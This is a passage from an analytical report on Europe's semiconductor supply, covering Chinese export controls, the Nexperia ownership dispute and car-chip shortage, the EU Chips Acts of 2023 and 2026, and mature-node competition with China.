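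The Chinese government paused the October measures for a year after presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Egan, Fisch and colleagues, in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, describe the pause as what China gave in exchange for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. That suspension now ends on the same day. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

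| Chinese measure | Whom it covers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, August 2023 | Buyers everywhere | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | Buyers in the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | Buyers everywhere | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, April 2025 | Those organisations | Suspended until January 2027 |
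| More rare earths, foreign-made goods, industrial diamonds and battery technology, October 2025 | Buyers everywhere | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce has therefore helped American buyers more than European ones. Two of the three suspensions lift bans on supplying American buyers, while European buyers still face the licensing requirements that caused the stoppages of 2025. Suspending the bans does not remove licensing for American buyers either. Exporters must still apply to MOFCOM case by case to supply the 16 American organisations, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains.

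### A Dutch company with a Chinese owner

The Chinese restriction that most damaged European carmakers applied to a single company, Nexperia of Nijmegen, rather than to a raw material. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple components. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

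Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and shipped them to Asia. Its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines packaged and tested the chips, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated 19 November. According to press reports, Nexperia packaged about 70% of its chips in China, most of them at one plant in Dongguan.

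From 2023, Dutch and European managers worked on plans to make Nexperia less dependent on China through an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder. Zhang Xuezheng, who controlled Wingtech and was Nexperia's chief executive, rejected the plans. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials told Dutch officials that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang also pushed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from another company he owned. Nexperia needed $70 million to $80 million worth, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

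### Seven weeks in autumn 2025

On 29 September the United States released the Affiliates Rule, which applied to Nexperia through Wingtech. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) mentions a 60-day grace period.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since it became law in 1952. His order allowed him, for up to a year, to block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or future in Europe. It did not restrict ordinary production or exports. The public did not learn of the order until 12 October.

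On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang the same day, without a hearing. On 7 October, after hearing the parties, it kept him suspended, gave a temporary director the deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

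By then MOFCOM had already acted. On 4 October it barred Nexperia's Chinese sites and their subcontractors from exporting certain components made in China.

The company then began to split. According to Techzine, staff in China received letters telling them to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the Chinese unit started selling only within China and only in yuan. On 26 October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending the unit wafers because of unpaid bills. Finished chips also could not leave China.

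Carmakers had few chips in reserve. Volkswagen said at the end of October that it had enough to last until the end of the following week, and the European carmakers' association said some of its members had only a few days' supply. The car-parts maker Bosch cut working hours at two German plants. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico, reduced output in the United States and Canada, and estimated that the shortage would cost it about ¥150 billion (about $1 billion) in operating profit.

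Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and two days later China announced exemptions for eligible buyers. Senior EU officials "appeared unaware" of the breakthrough when they discussed Nexperia on 31 October, according to a letter from an American congressman seen by the South China Morning Post. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November after two days of talks in Beijing, but Nexperia still has to tell the ministry if it moves production equipment or knowledge between sites.

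The export ban lasted about a month, but by the time officials relaxed it, the two halves of Nexperia were no longer working together, and chip supplies did not return to normal. In late November Nexperia warned that customers in several industries would soon have to halt production because its Chinese unit was not cooperating. Sterling and Meijer reported for Reuters in February 2026 that shortages were still affecting carmakers.

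### How a two-cent part stops a car plant

Nexperia ships more than 110 billion components a year. Wingtech's semiconductor division, which is essentially Nexperia, had about $2 billion in revenue in 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit*, so the average component sells for less than two cents. A Volkswagen contains around 2,000 Nexperia chips, according to Techzine. At that average price they would cost less than $40 in total, though car-grade parts probably cost more.

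A control unit missing one transistor is useless, and a car cannot leave the factory without that control unit. The damage therefore depends far more on the value of the car than on the price of the transistor. Honda's estimated loss alone equals about half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

Infineon and others sell similar components, and many of Nexperia's parts have a substitute that fits the same circuit board. But these suppliers did not have billions of spare parts ready, and carmakers have to test a replacement before using it in brakes or airbags. Making more wafers in Europe would not have solved the problem, because Nexperia already had wafers there and lacked enough packaging plants outside China. Some carmakers bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipped them to the Chinese unit themselves, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

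The cheapest protection is a larger stock. At $40 a car, a manufacturer that builds a million cars a year could hold six months' supply for about $20 million. But carmakers mostly buy finished control units, so their suppliers would have to hold the stock, and they have little reason to pay for it.

### Who caused the shortage

The Dutch government alleges that Zhang was moving equipment, money and intellectual property to his own foreign company, and planned to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once he had moved enough. In a November letter, the ministry said Nexperia's wafer production would soon have disappeared from Europe. The ministry exaggerated in calling Nexperia the last company able to make legacy chips in Europe, since Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Bosch and NXP all have factories there. The court has not yet established mismanagement, but in February 2026 it found enough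 evidence to order a full investigation.

Karremans denied any American pressure, and the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had told parliament in October that he acted without instructions from any country. That may well be true, but American policy still set off much of the dispute. The court found indications that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy because sanctions were approaching, without consulting the other directors. The Dutch government was also trying to get Nexperia exempted from the Affiliates Rule, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

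Wingtech calls the intervention a disproportionate deprivation of property and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors. Its lawyers told the court that the intervention had "blindsided" the company, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. In early 2026 Wingtech began seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands through international arbitration. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal replies in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost the right to vote them. That is legally correct, but an owner who cannot choose the managers for more than a year has lost most of the benefit of ownership.

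The Chinese government says the Dutch side caused the crisis. A ministry spokesperson quoted by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) said supply was stable before the Dutch interfered, and MOFCOM also blames the halt in wafer shipments. Chips were flowing normally in September, but it was the Chinese export ban that stopped shipments, not the Dutch order. The wafer halt worsened the crisis three weeks later. Nexperia says that it kept selling wafers directly to customers and that its Chinese unit had enough stock for several months.

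MOFCOM also claims that the Dutch ministry pushed for the court ruling. The Dutch government describes the court case as "completely separate" from its order, but the ministry wrote in its letter that the state joined the case to explain the order and the public interests involved. The court says the order played no part in its decision of February 2026.

### One company becomes two

Nexperia's Chinese unit said in December 2025 that it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026. In March 2026 it announced small batches of chips on 30-centimetre wafers, which it called a breakthrough. The same month, Nexperia disabled many of its Chinese employees' work accounts, and the Chinese government warned of another chip crisis (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry cautions Nexperia over actions threatening chip supply chain*, 2026). Nexperia replied that managers in China had been separating their computer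 systems from the rest of the company's since late 2025 (RX Electronics, *Nexperia BV Clarifies IT Governance Actions and Denies Impact on China Operations*, 2026).

In May, Wingtech sued in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. The court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets in August. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

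On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and not to obstruct Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed managers are now asking investors about taking a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed letting Wingtech keep the Chinese business and selling control of the rest, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia is also adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

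### Needing an American licence and needing a Chinese one

A Chinese export refusal disrupts European companies sooner than an American one, because China controls materials and finished components that factories use up every day. The United States controls design software, machines and their servicing, and a European company that lost access to them could usually keep working for months with what it already had.

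Europe's dependence on American technology is harder to escape than its dependence on China. Packaging a diode is not difficult, and Nexperia expects to replace much of its Chinese capacity within a year or two. Refining gallium or rare earths outside China takes longer and costs more, but the chemistry is well known. Nobody could replace Synopsys, Cadence and the American toolmakers that quickly. Chinese companies have strong reasons to try, but they have not managed it for the most advanced chips.

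So far the United States has treated Europe better than China has. EU countries can buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, and Washington has not cut off European chip designers. China's licence requirements for materials apply to Europe by default, and China used an export control against Nexperia, a European company, after a decision by a European government. Either government can change its controls within days, as the United States did with its letters on design software, so good treatment in the past offers Europe limited protection.

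A company that satisfies one government can also anger the other. Nexperia risked American restrictions because its owner, Wingtech, was Chinese. When the Dutch authorities limited Wingtech's power, China stopped Nexperia's exports. The Dutch court transferred Wingtech's voting rights but not its shares, so if the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, it will again cover Nexperia unless Washington grants an exemption. Cutting Wingtech's stake below 50% would probably free Nexperia from the rule, but Wingtech calls that expropriation, and the Chinese government would still control exports from Dongguan.

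## What the European Union has tried: the Chips Acts of 2023 and 2026

The Nexperia shortage was the second chip shortage in five years to stop European car factories. The insurer Allianz estimates that the first, in 2021 and 2022, cost the European car industry about €100 billion. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for a European chip industry in September 2021 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Those plans became the European Chips Act, which has been in force since September 2023. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0.

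### What the 2023 Act does

The Act has three parts, called pillars. Pillar I pays for shared research facilities, mainly five pilot lines, small production lines where companies and researchers try out new manufacturing processes. It also funds the shared design platform, advice centres in every member state, work on quantum chips and investments in start-ups. Under Pillar II, governments can subsidise new factories and are expected to speed up permits. Pillar III sets up a board of national officials to watch for shortages and creates emergency powers for severe ones.

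EU competition law generally forbids subsidies that favour one company over another, and the Commission must approve exceptions. Under Pillar II, a factory can qualify if it is a first-of-a-kind facility, meaning that nobody in the EU already has, or has committed to build, a plant with the same process, material or product. The subsidy may cover the funding gap, which is the project's cost minus what the company can expect to earn from it. If a factory costs €10 billion and its future profits are worth €7 billion today, the company would lose €3 billion by building it without aid, so the government may pay up to that amount. In return, the owner must serve critical customers first in a crisis.

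This test rewards novelty, which does not necessarily make supply more secure. A copy of a useful factory may not qualify, even though it would add as much capacity as the original. An ordinary packaging plant for diodes would not qualify either, although in 2025 one would have helped carmakers more than any new manufacturing process.

The Commission hoped the Act would mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030, but only €3.3 billion of that was to come from the EU budget. National governments have to provide most of the public money, so rich countries can offer far more than poor ones.

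### A fifth of what?

The policy's best-known goal is a 20% share of world chip production by 2030. A 2022 EU law on digital targets defines this goal in terms of the value of cutting-edge chips produced in the EU. Read literally, that covers only the newest chips, made in EU factories, whoever owns them. The European Commission usually reports the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU instead. The table uses figures from the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which takes them from the research company IDC.

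| What the share measures | 2023 | 2030, without new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of EU-headquartered companies, whole value chain | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Revenue of EU-headquartered companies, chips only | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Wafer capacity of factories in the EU | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The Commission's familiar "less than 10%" supposedly covers the whole value chain, but it fits the figures for chips alone much better.

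Europe's share of the chip industry depends on how it is counted. Intel's factory in Leixlip, Ireland, can process about 35,000 wafers a month using 3 nm-class technology, which is all the leading-edge capacity in the EU, but it adds nothing to the European share when companies are counted by headquarters. The same method raises Europe's share in design software. Siemens is the main reason European companies appear to have a fifth of the world's design-software revenue, although American law covers its product.

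Neither method shows whether European factories make what European buyers need. In 2024 the EU used €55 billion worth of chips and imported about four-fifths of them. That share includes some chips partly made in Europe, because a die made in Dresden and packaged in Malaysia counts as an import when it returns.

Whichever way the Commission counts, 20% is far away. EU factories could process 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023, and the Commission expects 1.39 million in 2030. If 1.39 million is 8.1% of the world total, factories elsewhere will have about 15.8 million. To hold a fifth, the EU would need a quarter as much capacity as everyone else combined:

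15.8 million / 4 = 3.9 million wafers a month

That is nearly four times the capacity of 2023. Closing the shortfall of 2.5 million wafers a month would take more than sixty large factories, each producing 40,000 wafers a month. If the shortfall is measured by value, fewer factories could close it by making expensive chips, which helps to explain why a leading-edge plant appeals to politicians.

In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reached much the same conclusion in *The EU's strategy for microchips*: the EU would have to roughly quadruple its capacity and was far from doing so. The report cited a Commission forecast that the EU's share of the value chain would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The newer IDC figures show the EU already at 11.7% in 2023, with no gain afterwards.

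The auditors also explained that the Commission has little influence over the result because it has no mandate to coordinate national spending and controls only about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the €86 billion they expected governments and companies to spend by 2030. By comparison, the world's leading manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023.

### What the first Act achieved

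The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives as its main evidence of success more than €52 billion of public and private money committed to factories under Pillar II. Other official totals differ because they cover different things. The impact assessment gives about €80 billion for announced or planned investment, but only €31.6 billion for the eleven first-of-a-kind projects the Commission had approved by the end of 2025. The Commission's undated notice *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* gives over €33 billion for more than twenty decisions, perhaps because it counts several decisions about the same project. None of these totals shows how much companies would have invested without the Act.

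EU capacity is forecast to grow by 30% by 2030 if companies finish the projects they have started, but the impact assessment says in one place that this growth has already happened.

Pillar I has produced five pilot lines, which operate to varying degrees, and an advice centre in every member state. The part of the start-up fund that invests directly spent its €300 million on 24 companies within two years. But small companies told the Commission that the pilot lines were hard to get into and prohibitively expensive. This is a serious fault, because the lines are meant to help these companies turn research into products. The Commission concludes that European sovereignty "has not yet materially improved".

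*From Crisis to Strategic Vision* (2025), a paper by Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology manufacturers, credits the Act with mobilising investment but criticises its overambitious targets, slow processes and narrow scope. Orgalim's members include chip users with an interest in wider subsidies, but the auditors had already criticised the targets as overambitious, and the Nexperia shortage that autumn had just illustrated the problem with the Act's narrow scope.

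### Magdeburg

Intel's two planned leading-edge factories in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, were supposed to bring the EU much closer to its target. When Intel announced them in March 2022, the cost was €17 billion. By June 2023 it had risen to more than €30 billion, and the German government had raised its promised subsidy from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024, after a quarterly loss of $1.6 billion, and cancelled it in July 2025 together with a packaging plant in Poland. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that Intel had invested "too much, too soon – without adequate demand".

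Germany had offered to pay about a third of the cost of Intel's Magdeburg factory. By the wafer-cost calculation used earlier for American factories, a subsidy of that size makes up for leaving roughly a third of a factory idle. Intel risked leaving much more of it idle, because its foundry had attracted few outside customers and its own processors were losing ground to AMD's. Samsung's Texas plant had similar trouble and recovered when Tesla placed a large order, but no customer placed such an order for Magdeburg.

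A larger subsidy would probably not have saved the project. Intel would still have had to find some €20 billion of its own while it was laying off thousands of people and could not fill the factories it already had. In that position, a foreign plant it had not started building was a natural one to cancel.

Germany lost more than three years but little money, since it had not paid the subsidy. The damage to EU policy was greater, because the Magdeburg project alone would have cost about as much as all eleven first-of-a-kind projects approved by the end of 2025. Three months before the cancellation, the auditors had warned that the policy relied on a few very large projects, so the failure of any one could set back the whole sector.

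### What the 2026 proposal would change

The Commission proposed the first Act without an impact assessment, citing urgency. It wrote one for the second Act, and the table below matches the five causes of trouble the Commission identified there with the measures that address them most directly.

| Cause | Evidence | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Governments use chip supplies as leverage | American and Chinese export controls | Strategic projects; crisis powers |
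| Weak design and manufacturing | European fabless companies earn under 1% of world fabless revenue | Strategic projects; wider first-of-a-kind aid; faster permits |
| Start-ups cannot grow | European technology start-ups raise about a tenth as much as American ones in later funding rounds | More money for growing companies; moving pilot-line technology into factories |
| Little European demand for advanced European chips | American-owned companies hold 96% of the EU data-centre chip market | Public purchases of new technology; a supply criterion in public tenders |
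| Authorities know too little about supply chains | Companies gave too little data in voluntary surveys | An information platform; data requests before a crisis |

The largest change is that the Commission could select cross-border strategic projects and support them with EU money, instead of waiting for a company and a national government to bring it a plan. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) list six areas and estimate the combined public and private cost of three: a leading-edge factory for €20 billion to €40 billion, a memory factory for €15 billion to €30 billion, and a programme to design leading-edge chips for €8 billion to €12 billion. The other three have no estimate. They are AI computing systems, a processor for self-driving cars, and weak links in the supply chain, which could include a packaging and testing plant for European industry.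 Work on those weak links is the most likely to prevent another case like Nexperia, and is probably among the cheapest.

Aid for first-of-a-kind facilities would extend to the whole supply chain, including specialty materials, circuit boards, packaging and design work closely tied to manufacturing. This would correct the first Act's concentration on wafer factories. A plant would still have to be new to the EU in some respect, so the rule would favour unusual plants over useful copies of existing ones, as it does now.

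Faster permits should help a little. The Commission estimates that permits and design take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, and that a year's delay adds 5% to a project's cost. The extra time therefore adds 7.5 / 12 × 5%, or about 3%, which is €625 million on a €20 billion factory. This is much less than the cost gap the Commission finds between Europe and its competitors.

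### Creating demand

The first Act mostly supported supply, while the second would also use public money to create demand. Public bodies could buy new chips before a commercial market exists, and the EU would fund "grand challenges", such as computing that uses a thousandth of today's energy. One suggested goal is to get chips from 100 fabless start-ups into production by 2035.

Public buyers could also give weight to security of supply when buying equipment for critical infrastructure. A grid operator, for example, might prefer a control system whose maker can show that no single country could cut off its chip supply. The idea is sensible, but the criterion is optional, and a supplier that buys finished circuit boards may not know where every chip came from. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, said the measure lacked the detail needed to judge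 its effect.

The board rejected the whole assessment in January 2026. It accepted a revised version in March but still found too little analysis of the risk of wasting money. That gap is awkward after Magdeburg, because the proposal is built around even larger projects.

### Information and crisis powers

During the Nexperia shortage, officials had no quick way to find out which companies depended on which parts. The Commission now wants an online platform where companies share combined data that reveal no trade secrets. In an emergency, the Commission could request information from the platform, or directly from companies that had not joined. Members would be exempt from individual requests, which gives companies a reason to join. But combined data can hide the most important details, such as one plant in Dongguan that packages a large share of a company's chips.

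The emergency powers would stay as they are. If a shortage threatens critical sectors, the Council, which represents the national governments, can declare a crisis for up to 12 months on a proposal from the Commission. One passage of the explanatory memorandum assigns this power to the Commission, apparently a leftover from the first Act's original draft. During a crisis, the Commission can demand production data, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and order certain factories to serve critical customers first, even if they have to break other contracts.

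The Council did not declare a crisis over Nexperia. Doing so would have achieved little because the finished chips were in China, where European priority orders have no force. These powers will be more useful when the EU has more packaging plants of its own.

### Funding and progress in Parliament and Council

The proposal's budget section specifies only one spending programme, about €70 million for the information platform. Money for strategic projects has to come from member states, companies and the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and Parliament are still negotiating. The three projects with cost estimates would together cost €43 billion to €82 billion. In its July 2025 budget plan, the Commission proposed about €51.5 billion for all digital technology over the seven years, so national governments and companies would have to pay most of the cost of any large factory.

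In its paper *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), published on 5 November, the European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA) was still asking for funds reserved for semiconductors.

The proposal is not yet law, so the 2023 Act still applies. Parliament has referred the proposal to its industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Industry ministers debated it on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). On 2 December the European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, adopted an opinion asking for simpler procedures.

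### From a pilot line to a leading-edge factory

The most ambitious strategic project is a factory that would make leading-edge chips and also package them, joining small dies side by side or stacking them. The Commission suggests pilot production between 2030 and 2033. It names neither a location nor an operator, and the first step would be an informal call for companies to express interest.

The technical starting point is NanoIC, a pilot line for processes beyond 2 nm at imec in Leuven, Belgium. It costs about €2.5 billion, of which €1.4 billion is public money and the rest comes from ASML and other companies. Researchers use it to develop new transistors and wiring, and designers can use its exploratory design kits to test ideas for chips before a commercial process exists. Equipment makers can also try out new machines there alongside those of other suppliers.

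A pilot line can show that a process works but not that a factory will make money with it, because yield improves with volume and a research line processes comparatively few wafers. Imec's knowledge is also available to companies from outside Europe. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all work with imec and already have factories where they can use the results. The Commission accepts that the project needs "credible technology and manufacturing partners", and only those three companies make 2 nm-class chips commercially.

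Without one of them, the European project would resemble Rapidus, which relies on a licensed process and almost entirely on public money. Even Rapidus aims for volume production in 2027, three to six years before the European plant would begin pilot production. TSMC's A14 process should also be in volume production well before the European pilot begins.

### The case for building it

Europe has no alternative if it loses access to Asian foundries. In 2023 Taiwan had 77% of the world's foundry capacity at 7 nm and below, and South Korea had the other 23%. Intel's Leixlip factory is in Europe, but it mainly makes the company's own products. A war over Taiwan could reduce world output by around 10%, according to an estimate in the impact assessment. European armed forces, telecoms companies and hospitals would then compete for chips with much larger American buyers.

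The Commission also worries that European chip companies' growth will slow. It expects their revenue to grow by 7.7% a year until 2030 and by 5% a year after that, because most of the market's growth is in AI chips, which they don't make. Supporters of building a factory hope it would attract designers and suppliers, as TSMC did around Hsinchu in Taiwan. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended in his 2024 report on competitiveness that Europe concentrate its resources on one large producer of advanced chips.

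### Cost, customers and continued dependence

The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* warns that the EU may again attempt "too much with too little". The think tank favors strengthening what Europe already does well over concentrating on advanced chips, where Europe's capacities and needs do not match.

The Commission estimates that making chips costs about 16% less in the United States and Japan than in the EU, and that building a factory in South Korea costs half as much as in the EU. The South Korean figure is hard to believe for construction alone, because machines account for most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. It may include Korean subsidies. A grant covering a third of the investment could plausibly close a 16% gap, but it could not make a factory with twice TSMC's defect density competitive, because its large dies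 would cost more than twice as much as TSMC's.

Finding enough customers is a bigger problem. In the most optimistic reading of the Commission's forecasts, European carmakers will need eight million advanced processors a year around 2030, telecoms equipment makers one million, and robotics, defence and other industries another million. If each chip measures 4 cm² and the factory gets down to 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would hold about 143 chips, of which 67%, or 96, would work.

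10 million chips / 96 per wafer = about 104,000 wafers a year, or 8,700 a month

That would use less than half the capacity of a factory built for 20,000 wafers a month, even if the factory won every order. Chips twice as large would fill it completely, because fewer fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. But carmakers buy their processors from companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which choose the foundry and would have to be persuaded to move their designs from TSMC.

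European designers could choose a European factory, but there are few such designers. In June 2024 the research company IBS forecast 38 new European designs at 7 nm and below for 2025, or 1.2% of the world total, and 194 for 2030, or 4.1%. Many of those will be small products, and European designers have the same reasons as others to prefer the foundry whose last process worked.

A European factory would also depend on foreign suppliers. It would need American software and machines, so the foreign direct product rule would cover its advanced processors as it covers TSMC's. Japanese companies supply about 90% of photoresist and 93% of the mask blanks for EUV lithography. Another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes about 95% of the insulating film in the bases under large processors.

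European ownership would therefore bring less independence than the word "sovereignty" suggests. A factory in the EU would protect chip supplies against a war or blockade in Asia, but a plant owned by TSMC or Intel would provide much of the same protection. Paying Intel to reserve part of Leixlip for European designs, or persuading TSMC to build as it did in Kumamoto, would be a cheaper and faster first step than creating a European Rapidus. If governments still want their own plant, they should treat it as insurance and budget for annual losses as well as construction.

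### Four questions for any part of the industry

The table lists these considerations as four questions, with answers for leading-edge manufacturing. The same questions apply to less glamorous parts of the industry, where the answers may be better.

| Question | What to look for | Leading-edge manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Does Europe already do this well? | Experienced staff, working factories and paying customers | Excellent research and lithography; production only at Intel's Irish plant |
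| Would European buyers fill the factory? | Orders from companies that choose the manufacturer themselves | Demand is growing, but American designers place most of the orders |
| Can a subsidy close the cost gap? | Cost per working chip, at a realistic level of use | Perhaps for construction; not for a large gap in yield |
| Who could still cut it off? | Suppliers without a substitute, and how long stocks would last | The United States through software and machines; Japan through materials |

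European demand deserves the most weight, because a government that pays for a factory cannot easily keep it busy for twenty years. Dependence on foreign suppliers should rarely rule out an investment by itself, since every part of the chip industry depends on somebody abroad. How soon production would stop if supplies were cut off, and whether another supplier could step in, matter more. A factory with a year's stock of a Japanese chemical is much safer than a carmaker with one week's supply of Chinese-packaged diodes.

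## Whether Europe can hold its place in mature-node chips

European chip companies earn most of their money at mature nodes, and few of their products would gain much from a newer process. A microcontroller, the small computer on a chip that controls a window motor or a brake, keeps its program in flash memory, and conventional flash is very hard to make below 28 nm. Power-management chips handle 5 to more than 60 volts, which would destroy the thin insulation in a tiny transistor. The coils in radio chips and the light-sensing or moving parts in sensors do not shrink along with the transistors.

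Carmakers also dislike changing a chip that works. Under the usual standard, AEC-Q100, the supplier runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at high temperature, and none may fail. If 1% of the chips were bad, the chance that all 231 would survive is

0.99^231 = 9.8%

The test would therefore catch the problem nine times out of ten. But carmakers want failure rates closer to one in a million, and no test of 231 chips can show that. They rely instead on evidence from millions of cars already on the road with the same chip from the same production line. If the supplier moves the chip to another factory, it has to repeat much of the testing. A car model takes several years to develop, stays on sale for about seven and needs spare parts for another ten or more, so one chip design can stay in production for twenty years.

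### Where the European companies stand

In 2024 three of the five largest suppliers of car chips were European, according to TechInsights' *Semiconductor Supplier Shares 2024*. The other two were Texas Instruments, with 8% of the market, and Renesas of Japan, with 7%. The last column of the table uses data from the research company Yole, as reported in Signal Integrity Journal's *Infineon Technologies, NXP and STMicroelectronics Face Rising Competition*.

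| Company | Share of car-chip sales, 2024 | Strongest products |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 13% | Power modules, drivers, microcontrollers |
| NXP | 10% | Microcontrollers for in-car networks, radar, transceivers |
| STMicroelectronics | 9% | Single power components, chips for electric drive, microcontrollers |

Infineon kept first place in the $74.4 billion automotive chip market in 2025 with a 12.8% share, or about $9.5 billion (I-Connect007's *Infineon Further Extends Global Leadership in the Automotive Semiconductor Market*). Bosch is smaller, but TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Power Semiconductor Vendor Share* (2026) ranks it third in power chips for cars, behind Infineon and STMicroelectronics. Evertiq reports that Bosch will move its chip business into a separate division in January 2028 and plans to make more chips for outside customers.

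The weakness of this position is that cars are a small market. They accounted for about 9% of world chip sales in 2025 and will probably account for less than 5% in 2026, because AI has pushed up sales of other chips. STMicroelectronics' chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, said in November that some foundries and packaging firms "are disengaging" from mainstream technology, and Nexperia's interim chief called his company "totally oversubscribed" (Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026)). The German car-parts maker Aumovio expects chip prices to surge in 2027, according to Claims Journal's *BMW Supplier Sees 'Mind-Boggling' Chip-Price Rises on AI Demand* (2026). Car production was still stable in July, according to Huang's *AI-driven chip price increases put automakers on alert as shortages stay limited* (2026), but chip designers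 expect the squeeze to outlast the pandemic shortage. Liu (2026), in *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028*, reports that it may last through 2028.

### What China has built

SMIC had capacity for the equivalent of 1.117 million 20-centimetre (8-inch) wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3% of it, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That equals nearly 500,000 wafers of 30 centimetres, which have 2.25 times the area. Most of this capacity is for mature nodes. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, had capacity for the equivalent of about 226,000 30-centimetre wafers a month in the second quarter and ran at 102.8% of its rated capacity, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

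SMIC and Hua Hong are both expanding. SMIC added capacity equivalent to 9,000 large wafers a month in a single quarter. Hua Hong plans a line for 55,000 a month in Wuxi, which TrendForce's news service says will cost 3.8 billion yuan (a little over $500 million). That sum can hardly include the machines, since a plant of that size costs billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Nexchip, Silan and CR Micro are adding capacity for power and analogue chips, according to TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025). Infineon and STMicroelectronics also sell these types of chips.

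TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) estimates that Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the growth in mature-node capacity on 300 mm wafers. TSMC plans to reduce its own capacity of this kind over the next one to three years. In 2023, TrendForce expected China's share of all mature capacity to rise from 29% that year to 33% in 2027, and Taiwan's to fall from 49% to 42% (TechPowerUp, *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023*, 2023). A later forecast puts China's share of 28 nm capacity at 31% by 2027 (Liang, *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*).

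In 2026 demand for this capacity was strong enough to push prices up, although European and American officials have feared for years that it would flood the market with cheap chips. Hua Hong raised its prices by about 10% to 15%, according to 张, and its chairman said AI drives demand for more than half of the products its chips go into. SMIC has already sold all its output of one common type of power-management chip through the end of 2027.

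### State money and real demand

SMIC's investment during the last slump shows how much state backing matters. In 2023 its factories ran at about 75% of capacity, yet it invested about $7.5 billion, more than its revenue of $6.3 billion. Few private owners would have allowed so much investment at such a time. State funds own parts of several SMIC factories, and in the third quarter of 2026 about a third of the group's profit went to outside shareholders in its subsidiaries.

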